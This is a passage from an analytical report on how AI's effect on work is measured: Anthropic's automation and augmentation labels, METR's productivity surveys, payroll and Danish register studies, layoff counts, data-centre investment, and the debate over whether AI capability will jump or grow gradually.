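| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

The January 2026 edition restates the first pair as 56% and 41%. The later pairs add up to less than 100%, presumably because some conversations fit none of the patterns. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reported that augmentation was at 53% in February 2026.

Appel and colleagues offered two main explanations for the rise in automation. Models may have become more likely to get things right the first time, which would put more workers at risk of displacement. Or people may have learned to trust them with whole tasks, which would favour workers who adapt quickly. Between the first edition and August 2025, the share of conversations about writing new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share about fixing errors fell from 16.1% to 13.3%, which is consistent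 with models having improved.

But the share of directive conversations then fell by seven percentage points in three months, and the models are unlikely to have got worse. Claude Opus 4.5 came out soon after the November sample and Opus 4.6 at about the time of the February one, yet the augmentation share changed by only one point. The split between augmentation and automation in chats is therefore a poor measure of capability.

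### What breaks the series

Part of the change comes from the model that labels the conversations. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the edition before August 2025 and Sonnet 4 for the August data. When Appel and colleagues ran the older model on the August conversations, it labelled 45% of them as automation instead of 49%. That difference is as large as the fall in automation between August and November. With automation at 45%, augmentation would probably still have been ahead, so automation may not have overtaken it at all. Directive conversations rose with both models, so the switch doesn't fully explain that increase.

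The products also changed between August and November 2025, when Claude.ai gained file creation, a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next, and ways to customise how Claude works. Anthropic thinks these features may have encouraged people to stay involved. Meanwhile, programmers were moving their work from the chat website to Claude Code, which can lower the website's automation share even if nobody delegates less. For example, if people completely delegate 50 of 100 tasks on the website and then move 20 of those 50 to Claude Code, the website is left with 80 tasks, 30 of them delegated. Its automation share falls from 50% to 38%.

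Business records have a related problem. They cover the API, the programming interface that connects companies' own software to Claude. Automation made up 77% of this use in August 2025 and was still dominant in November. Anthropic reported a sharp fall in its March 2026 edition. But by then Claude Code accounted for a large share of the sampled API traffic, and it splits coding work into many small calls, which the labelling model labels as separate tasks. Over the same three months, the shares of two mostly automated kinds of work, sales outreach and financial trading, at least doubled. The fall is therefore weak evidence that companies gave work back to people.

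For the next edition, with data from spring 2026, Anthropic rebuilt its data collection and had a model rate how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more even when the kind of work was the same. The median blog post, for example, took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet models, the gap was 0.26 points. People may therefore hand over much more work when they switch products, even if the model is no better.

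### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code sessions counted individual decisions instead of giving each session one label. People made most of the planning decisions, and Claude made most of the execution decisions. These counts show little about how much each decision mattered, and one choice about what to build may matter more than fifty about which file to edit.

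Anthropic also found that each prompt led Claude to take about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. The average was about eight when the person made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

People who knew the subject got more work out of each prompt. A typical novice's prompt led to five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Novices' sessions succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. The comparison adjusts for the type and estimated value of the work, but it is less reliable because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was correcting Claude more than being corrected by it, so a session that went badly may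 have made its user look like a novice.

The work people gave Claude changed between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while data analysis and writing together grew from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what freelancers would charge, rose by 27%. Hua had found no sign that developers gave Claude harder tasks in the week after an upgrade, but this change took place over seven months, and some of the users were newcomers from management, sales and law.

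Evidence from outside Anthropic's records also points to human oversight. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 25,264 pull requests that three companies' agents produced for popular projects in mid-2025. Usually one person reviewed the agent's code, changed it, or did both.

### Consequential tasks

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study their own questions using its records. Anthropic says it could review their reports for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say in the findings. One group, at Stanford University, looked at how much is at stake in the work people bring to Claude.

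*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 Claude.ai chats from two weeks in April and May. The study used a model to rate each task by how hard it would be to undo, who would see the result and how much harm an error could do. The model classified 44% of tasks as consequential and another 12% as high-stakes, meaning irreversible or with major public, financial or legal effects.

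Anthropic described people as "delegating consequential tasks" in over half of Claude conversations. The figure is 56% of chats that contained a task to rate, or about 37% of all chats, because a third contained no such task. "Delegating" is also a strong word for much of what people did, since 72% of chats were at H4 on the Human Agency Scale, where the person leads and AI assists. Only 18% were at H1 or H2, where AI does the task with little or no human input. The AI-led share was 59% for making slide presentations but 5% for personal medical guidance. People used Claude's output unchanged in 21% of the chats with the lowest stakes and 13% of those with the highest.

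The 18% is far below the 45% of Claude.ai conversations that the Index had labelled as automation six months earlier. People's habits may have changed a little, but the two figures are based on very different questions. For example, a person who gives one precise instruction and takes the result may count as directive in the Index and as the leader on the Human Agency Scale. The sample also left out Claude Code and Cowork, where people delegate more.

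We should treat the exact percentages with caution for another reason. Shao and colleagues tested each of their questions on ten public conversations. At first the model's answers matched their own only 56% of the time, so they reworded the questions until the model got all ten right. This doesn't show how often the final wording works on other conversations. Anthropic says some of the outside groups' questions worked well on the public conversations, which are more casual, but produced misleading categories on conversations with Claude.

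### When delegation helps the worker and dialogue replaces her

None of these records follow a worker from one conversation to the next, so the labels can be misleading in both directions. If an accountant tells Claude to reformat forty invoices and uses the hour she saves to advise a client, her conversation counts as automation even though it has augmented her work. Handa and colleagues make the same point about simple tasks within a larger piece of work that a person directs.

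Suppose a support specialist spends a month using Claude to refine answers to her firm's fifty most common questions. Each conversation counts as augmentation. If the firm then connects the answers to its website and lays her off, the automation appears only in the API records, which don't link it to her.

How much people delegate to Claude doesn't show how skilled they are. In Claude Code, the people who knew their subject best delegated the most per prompt, as one would expect if delegation made skilled workers more productive. But in chat, people who had signed up at least six months earlier delegated less than newer users and succeeded more often. They may have learned to work with Claude, or people who got little out of it may have left.

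Programming has been moving from back-and-forth chat to more automated use through the API, and Anthropic expects this to change the affected jobs sooner. Some dialogue is little more than error correction. Shao and colleagues found friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, in half of all chats. The model alone caused 39% of it, and vague requests combined with the model's misreading of them caused another 42%. If a person mainly points out mistakes, a model that makes fewer of them will turn the same task from augmentation into automation.

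Because of this objection, researchers can't infer effects on jobs directly from these percentages, though the percentages still describe who did the work in a given session. To learn what happens to workers, researchers have to follow people or firms over time, or at least ask them. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. Interviews can't establish how much of the drop in hiring is due to AI, but conversation logs could not have revealed the drop at all, since they contain no record of the people a firm never hired.

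### Why people report more speed than value

Surveys can cover the rest of the job. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, respondents reported a median gain of 3 times in speed but 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on the question. METR asked about value in three ways. Respondents estimated how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. METR worded the first and third questions so that the answers should roughly match, with half the value corresponding to two months instead of one, but they did not.

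METR had expected the speed answers to be higher than the value answers, because people take on extra work that AI has made quick. It gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken thirty times as long without AI. In a 40-hour week, that is four hours on a 120-hour job. Even if AI does nothing for the other 36 hours, the week contains 156 hours' worth of work, a 3.9-fold speedup. If the website is a small convenience that nobody would have spent three weeks on, the value of the week has hardly changed. METR was surprised that the gap between the two answers wasn't larger. Speed can also miss some of the value, for instance when AI makes more important work possible.

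METR asked one of the value questions about three dates. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. If people exaggerate by the same factor every year, the rise of about 54% in the first year would still be correct. But respondents gave all three answers in one sitting, so they had to recall the 2025 figure and guess the 2027 one. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would better test whether gains are accelerating.

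### How far to trust self-reports

The reported gains may well be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. METR's own staff, who knew that developers in its first trial had felt faster while working more slowly, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Their estimates may be more accurate than the other groups', or they may have overcorrected for that result.

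METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains.

Other answers were consistent with large gains. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it used a model to estimate the salaries and partly because employers receive much of the value. Someone who wrongly believes that AI has doubled the value of their work could also give answers that fit that belief throughout the survey.

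The Economic Index Survey, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, is much larger and can compare answers with behaviour, because Anthropic linked about 9,700 respondents to samples of their Claude sessions. Of these respondents, 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in the scope of their work and 69% in its quality. These are the shares of people who reported any gain, so they don't show how large the gains were.

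People who delegated a larger share of their sessions expected AI to take on more of their tasks. They were also more optimistic about its effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. This may be because they get more out of AI, or because enthusiasts delegate more. The result didn't change much when Anthropic adjusted for how long people had used Claude.ai, but length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm.

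Heavy delegators were also as likely as others to say that they learned more with AI. This seems to conflict with the experiment in which students who had AI write their essays did no better a week later, though few students did this and they chose the method themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that people who report learning may also be losing skills.

Everyone in the survey sample uses Claude, and Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions in the period it studied. About 30% work in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% are women. The survey is therefore more useful for comparing groups of Claude users than for estimating what AI does for the average employee.

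METR is now trying to rely less on workers' memory. In another outside study of Anthropic's records, Claude reads Claude Code sessions and estimates how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compares that estimate with the time the person spent. Claude's estimates correlated with real completion times from an earlier developer study, and preliminary results show larger time savings with newer models. This method doesn't depend on workers' impressions of the gain, but it still measures speed, so the website that nobody needed would count as 120 hours of work.

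## What employment and output statistics show

Payroll records show how many people a firm employs and how old they are, which conversation logs do not. Eight decades of job titles and patents suggest that automation lowers demand for an occupation's labour and augmentation raises it. If AI follows the same pattern, jobs or pay should shrink where it takes over the work and hold up where it assists. National output statistics can't distinguish automation from augmentation, because both raise output per hour.

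### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for these marks in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They used GPT-4's ratings of individual tasks to rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect, then divided the occupations into fifths.

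Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the two most exposed fifths was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (89% of its November 2022 level instead of 110%).

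Older workers show no comparable gap. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations at the start. The whole shortfall is therefore little more than 1% of the sample's employment, so a large loss for this group can be hard to see in the total.

Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers also left their jobs less often than before, and this drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure. Base pay did not diverge in the same way.

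The 2025 versions of the study reported declines of 13% and then 16%, but those estimates adjusted for events at each firm. By the simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four percentage points over the next eleven months.

### Where AI automates and where it augments

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index's labels to separate automation from augmentation. They scored each occupation on overall use and on the shares of related Claude conversations that count as automation and as augmentation, then estimated all three relationships with employment together. Among the youngest workers, only automation was associated with significantly weaker employment, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase. This relationship faded with age. Among workers aged 41 to 49, each standard deviation increase in augmentation was associated with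 2.4 percentage points more employment growth.

This pattern held with the labels from March 2025 and with those from later editions. This is somewhat reassuring, because similar conversations easily get different labels. An error that affects all occupations equally would leave their ranking unchanged. But in the later editions, simply comparing occupations by augmentation alone gives mixed results.

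The losses and gains may also result from the same decision by a firm about how to use AI. If a senior developer uses an agent for the basic coding that a junior would have done, the agent augments the senior's job and removes the reason to hire the junior. Employment would then fall among young workers and hold steady or rise among experienced ones.

### Interest rates, overhiring and education

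Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and some firms had hired more people during the pandemic than they later needed. Either could have reduced hiring in exposed occupations even if AI had no effect. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when the researchers adjust for other differences between occupations. It covers workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records since 2018. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

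| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Education accounts for about half of it, and the rest could be due to chance. The market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

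Overhiring is harder to test. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise before ChatGPT's launch. AI can't have caused a rise that began before people had the tools. The study found the same pattern with the Index's automation labels and its augmentation labels. However, it measured unemployment risk by occupation, not the hiring of young people.

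In the ADP data, employment trends in exposed and other occupations also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. But by November 2022, employment in exposed occupations was roughly back to its pre-pandemic level relative to other occupations, so the later decline took it below that level. If the decline were only a correction of overhiring, it should have stopped at about the old level. The gap also persists when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

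Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in their sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

### The Danish registers

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links Danish surveys about chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. Its first version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, drew on surveys from late 2023 and 2024 that covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to estimate how AI adoption affected workers and workplaces.

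The revised *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reports no effect on Danish workers' earnings or recorded hours, and rules out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. It reports the same for early-career jobs, intensive users and workers who said AI had helped them a lot.

According to the March 2026 update, work changed in other ways. Employers created new tasks, such as overseeing AI. Some adopters moved into higher-paying occupations where chatbots are more useful, but too few to raise average earnings.

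Part of the conflict with the American result may come from timing. The Danish estimates stop around the end of 2024, before coding agents spread, while the ADP data run to June 2026. The comparisons also have opposite weaknesses. If AI makes every employer in an occupation more reluctant to hire, comparing adopters with non-adopters won't show the decline. Comparing occupations would show it, but would also include the effects of anything else that happened to those occupations.

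The 2% limit applies to pay and hours, not to output. If an employee saves three hours a week with a chatbot and spends them on other work, their hours stay the same and their salary probably does too. The Danish result therefore rules out large early effects on the average adopter's pay, but not a substantial gain in productivity.

### Payrolls and layoffs in late 2026

US payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. One economist Rainey quotes took this to mean that employers had run out of people to hire. Weak job growth alone is therefore poor evidence that AI is replacing workers.

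Counts of layoffs attributed to AI seem more direct, but they leave out openings that firms never advertise, which account for most of the loss in the ADP data. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count includes only announced layoffs for which the company named AI as the reason.

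The monthly figures are also erratic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 AI-attributed cuts in May and 1,265 in October. The November figure was about 21,000, based on AI's 28% share of all announced cuts (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026) and a total of 75,321 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Model capability did not fall and recover over those months, so it cannot explain these swings. Announcements can also cover cuts planned years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

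Some of these cuts may involve neither automation nor augmentation. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that money for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. A company that dismisses staff to pay for data centres can truthfully give AI as the reason, even if no model does any of the work they did.

### Building data centres and using AI

Building data centres also creates jobs, though these last only until the buildings are finished. Goldman estimates that employment in the kinds of construction they require has risen to 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022.

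Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the AI boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces. About one percentage point of that was imported equipment, which doesn't add to US GDP, so the buildout raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Together with the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend, it raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

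None of the construction gain depends on AI being useful. Wiring a data centre takes just as many electricians even if the centre is never used. The boom can also mask job losses elsewhere. If Furman's estimate is right, unemployment would have been about 4.3% in November without the boom, so some office workers could have lost their jobs to AI while the national rate stayed low.

Furman left any productivity gains from using AI out of the simulation. He believes they have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the recent rise in productivity growth probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports the opposite view, from an economist who attributes a doubling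 of productivity growth in 2025 to AI.

The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so researchers must infer its effect. Highfill and Samuels, in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, found that AI raised productivity and was accompanied by a shift towards younger, less educated workers. That shift is hard to reconcile with the ADP data. The paper's results were less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

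### From task savings to national productivity

A rough calculation shows how large the effect ought to be:

**share of workers who use AI × share of their work it affects × share of time saved on that work = share of all working time saved**

Estimates of AI adoption vary. Lichtenberg cites a Census Bureau estimate that 25.0% of US workplaces use AI, while surveys of workers have found rates close to 50%. If 40% of workers use AI, it affects a fifth of their work, and it saves a quarter of the time spent on that work, then the country saves 2% of its working time (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.02). If workers use the saved time as productively as the rest of their time, output per hour rises by about 2%, or half a percentage point a year over four years.

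Suppose a new model saves three quarters of the time on the same work, raising the speedup from 1.3-fold to fourfold. Many users get the model immediately, but after a year only one in ten has changed how they work enough to benefit from it.

| | Share of workers | Work affected | Time saved there | Working time saved nationally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 40% | 20% | 25% | 2.0% |
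| A year later, old way of working | 36% | 20% | 25% | 1.8% |
| A year later, new way of working | 4% | 20% | 75% | 0.6% |
| All AI users working the new way | 40% | 20% | 75% | 6.0% |

The total after a year is 2.4%, so the jump has added 0.4 points, or 0.2 if people spend half of the extra time on things nobody values much. Economists can't agree on why productivity growth doubled in 2025, so they would be very unlikely to recognise an effect this small. Once all AI users had changed how they work, output per hour would be more than 4% higher than before the new model, but spread over five years that is less than a point a year.

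A model that people could use for far more of their work would have a more visible effect on employment and output statistics. If early adopters delegated 60% of their work to it instead of 20%, the national saving would reach 3.6% within the year. Hua's study of model upgrades suggests that developers do not change what they delegate that quickly, at least in the first week after an upgrade.

Reorganisation can lower measured productivity at first. If ten of a firm's 100 employees spend a year rebuilding its processes around an AI agent, the other 90 produce everything it sells. The new processes raise output only later, so measured productivity falls before it rises. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, has applied it to AI.

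Employment can lag for just as long. Suppose an agent becomes able to do half the work of a 100-person department overnight, and the firm stops hiring but dismisses nobody. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, the department still has 90 people after a year and takes more than six years to shrink to 50. Layoffs stay at zero throughout, and the first people to lose out are the ten applicants the firm would otherwise have hired in the first year.

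## Which observations would distinguish a jump from gradual gains

Employment and output statistics would show a jump in AI capability years late, if at all, so noticing one promptly requires other observations. Which observations to look for depends partly on what happens just before a jump, which researchers disagree about.

### Weaker versions first, or thresholds

The fullest exchange on this question is *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky answers an essay by Paul Christiano point by point and the two then debate. Both study the dangers of advanced AI and expect it to become far more capable than people, but they disagree about how gradual the progress towards that point will be.

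Christiano expects a weaker but useful version of each ability to come first, because if a system would be very valuable, a slightly worse one is usually worth building earlier. He expected bad coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and large gains in programming speed well before anything more dramatic. He guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's newly released code-writing model, would start at under $10 million a year and double every year. As a test for the whole economy, he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

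Gradual gains need not be slow. Christiano imagines AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after three. If the first doubling took a year and each one took half as long as the last, all of them would fit into two years, unless a shortage of something like chips slowed progress. A leap from almost no effect on research speed to an enormous one would therefore be evidence against his view, but faster research alone would not.

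Yudkowsky expects such leaps because small improvements can carry a system over a threshold. He compares AI that improves AI to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average, but in an almost identical reactor where each releases 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 rounds. He grants that every powerful system will have had precursors, but says a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect.

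He also thinks regulation and slow organisations will keep weaker systems from changing the economy much. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes years. World economic growth could then stay near 5% a year until a system can get around such obstacles.

The two views differ in how much they rule out in advance. Christiano predicts rising revenue in many industries and, eventually, trillions of dollars of investment. Yudkowsky called that level of investment "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. But he said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano objected that someone who rules out so little in advance can't later claim that events proved him right.

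Events since 2021 have looked more like Christiano's forecast. Coding tools found customers at every stage from autocomplete to agents, and spending on data centres has risen well above its earlier trend. This is only weak evidence against thresholds, because Yudkowsky's firmest predictions are about a system nobody has built. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, accepts that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown fairly smoothly, but argues that smooth growth can still cross a threshold and that nobody knows where the thresholds are.

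### A bet on a medal

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for predictions that would separate their views and found very few. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records one, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 2022 and 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. To someone who had found them equally credible, a gold medal would make Yudkowsky twice as credible as Christiano, while four years without one would favour Christiano by only about 10%. Christiano wrote that a medal might also raise his estimate of the chance of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%.

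In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Commenters disagreed about whether this met the terms of the bet. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI argues that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Models of the same ability could have missed the medal with a slightly different set of problems, so reaching a pass-or-fail milestone is weak evidence of how fast a system was improving at the time.

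### The human precedent

The main historical argument for thresholds comes from human evolution. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew in small steps, yet only humans have built nuclear reactors.

Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change could improve those abilities enormously without having appeared earlier. He argues that AI developers aim at usefulness directly and should find such changes as soon as they are available. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows that such changes exist, because a small addition to an animal adapted to making hand axes and outwitting rivals was enough for nuclear physics.

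*Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that developers may not find every simple, powerful change promptly. The field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. If ideas and computing power are complements, an idea found late may produce a bigger jump than the same idea found early, because developers can apply it with far more computing power. If they are substitutes, steady growth in computing power keeps progress gradual even when there are long gaps between ideas.

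A different reply, from *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, is that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. Almost everything an animal learns dies with it, while human culture passes on some of what people learn. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers can't get a comparable speedup by saving learning that would otherwise be lost, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model.

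This is the most persuasive of the replies because it explains the size of the human leap instead of only noting that evolution and engineering differ. It does not rule out a fast takeoff, however. According to *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, one could still happen if AI contributed more to AI research than people do, or if it gathered its own training data much faster than scientists can. Either would produce signs that we couldn't predict from human evolution, such as a research group whose progress speeds up without more staff or computers.

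### Measuring a jump in years

People often call any impressive model a jump, so it helps to have a unit. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by a group that studies the future of AI, measures how early a result arrived compared with the previous trend:

**size of jump in years = (new result − result the trend predicted) / previous gain per year**

Suppose a capability score has been rising by 13.6 points a year. The trend predicts 150 for a new model, and the model scores 160. The 10-point jump equals 10/13.6, or 0.74, years of progress at the earlier rate, about nine months.

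This figure depends on the slope. If the earlier rise was 12 points a year, the jump is ten months, and if it was 16, the jump is seven and a half. How far models usually fall from the line also matters. If they often land 15 points above or below it, a model 10 points above is not unusual. AI Impacts therefore judges separately whether a result clearly departs from the past trend, and calls the jump robust if it does.

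A change in slope takes longer to notice than a jump in level. If the yearly gain rises by half, from 13.6 to 20.4 points, the gap between new models and the old trend line grows by 6.8 points a year. The gap takes about 18 months to reach the 10 points that a level jump produces in a day.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports AI Impacts' results from applying the measure to 37 technological trends (the investigation's main page counts 38). Ten events produced large, robust jumps, each equal to at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Another 53 events were smaller or less robust. Five of these were clear jumps of 10 to 100 years, and the other 48 occurred in trends too irregular to confirm a jump.

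AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump in general. Even in this sample, only about a third of the trends had a large, robust jump, and on average only 1.4% of new data points produced one. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* questions whether the comparison applies to AI, since few other technologies depend so directly on a resource that gets exponentially cheaper.

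In the historical cases, the size of a jump also depends on the trend used for comparison. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper trend for warships. It was a commercial failure, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years, so the jump in size did not lead to lasting faster growth. In 1987, by contrast, a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance by 140 years' worth of progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

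AI Impacts found that jumps were more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of performance closer to the product's purpose, such as the cotton a worker can clean in a day. Eleven of the 16 trends in product features had a jump equal to at least a century of progress at the previous rate, compared with none of the six trends in product performance. The samples are small, but the pattern fits Christiano's argument that progress is smoother on the measures people try hardest to improve.

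Some jumps were predictable. Aeroplanes grew steadily faster from 1903, but none had the range to cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919, when one did so about four times as fast as the best liner. The record crossing speed jumped because it now reflected sixteen years of gains in aeroplane speed. Anyone who had followed both speed and range could have seen this coming. An AI system that is fast and cheap but too unreliable to work alone could produce a similar jump in output once it becomes reliable enough.

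AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the AI trends it checked. Chess programs made no jump that large between 1984 and 2018, though AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points to a smaller one, of about five years, in 2007. But ten years is a very high bar for a fast-moving field. To meet it in the example above, a model would have to be 136 points above the line.

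### Five ways to see a jump that isn't there

**Pass-or-fail scoring.** Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the result.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right | Average number of steps up to the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 5 |
| 90% | 12% | 10 |
| 95% | 36% | 20 |
| 99% | 82% | 100 |

On a long task where every step must succeed, a model that improves from 80% to 90% accuracy per step still fails nearly every time. Improving from 90% to 99% can then take it from mostly failing to mostly succeeding.

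This effect is central to a dispute over "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used the term for abilities that appear only in larger models and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in reply, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that most of the apparent suddenness comes from the scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the models' improvement with size looked smooth.

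The reply shows that the underlying skill can grow steadily, but the change in usefulness is still real because a nearly correct invoice is still wrong. Reporting both pass rates and partial credit would help in detecting a jump in capability. If only the pass rate leaps, the change may have been predictable from the trend in partial credit. If both leap, the scoring method is a less likely explanation.

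A developer can train a model on problems much like those in a well-known test, and its score will rise more than its general ability. New or secret tests on unrelated subjects help to reveal when this has happened. One of AI Impacts' ten large jumps has a similar explanation. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. But its shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly and it could barely hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun had been possible for some time and nobody had thought it worth building.

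A larger computing budget can put a model above the trend line even if its methods are no more advanced than anyone else's. If every doubling of the computing power used in training adds five points, a company that spends four times as much as usual gets a model ten points above the line. The model really is better, but the company can repeat the gain only by quadrupling its budget again. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, for this reason. Yudkowsky counts it as a break in the trend. Christiano suspects that playing strength would look smooth if plotted against research spending, since Google's DeepMind put a large team on a problem that individual programmers had worked on before, though he admitted that he did not know the history in detail.

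A better harness, the software that gives a model tools, stores its notes and lets it retry after a mistake, can raise scores without any change to the model. Running older models in the same harness shows how much of the gain comes from the software. The distinction hardly matters to an employer, since the whole system does more either way, but it matters for forecasting because developers can add a missing tool only once.

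Companies choose when to release a model, which can be long after they build it. When OpenAI announced its olympiad result, it said it did not plan to release a model that good at mathematics for many months. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes the announcement.

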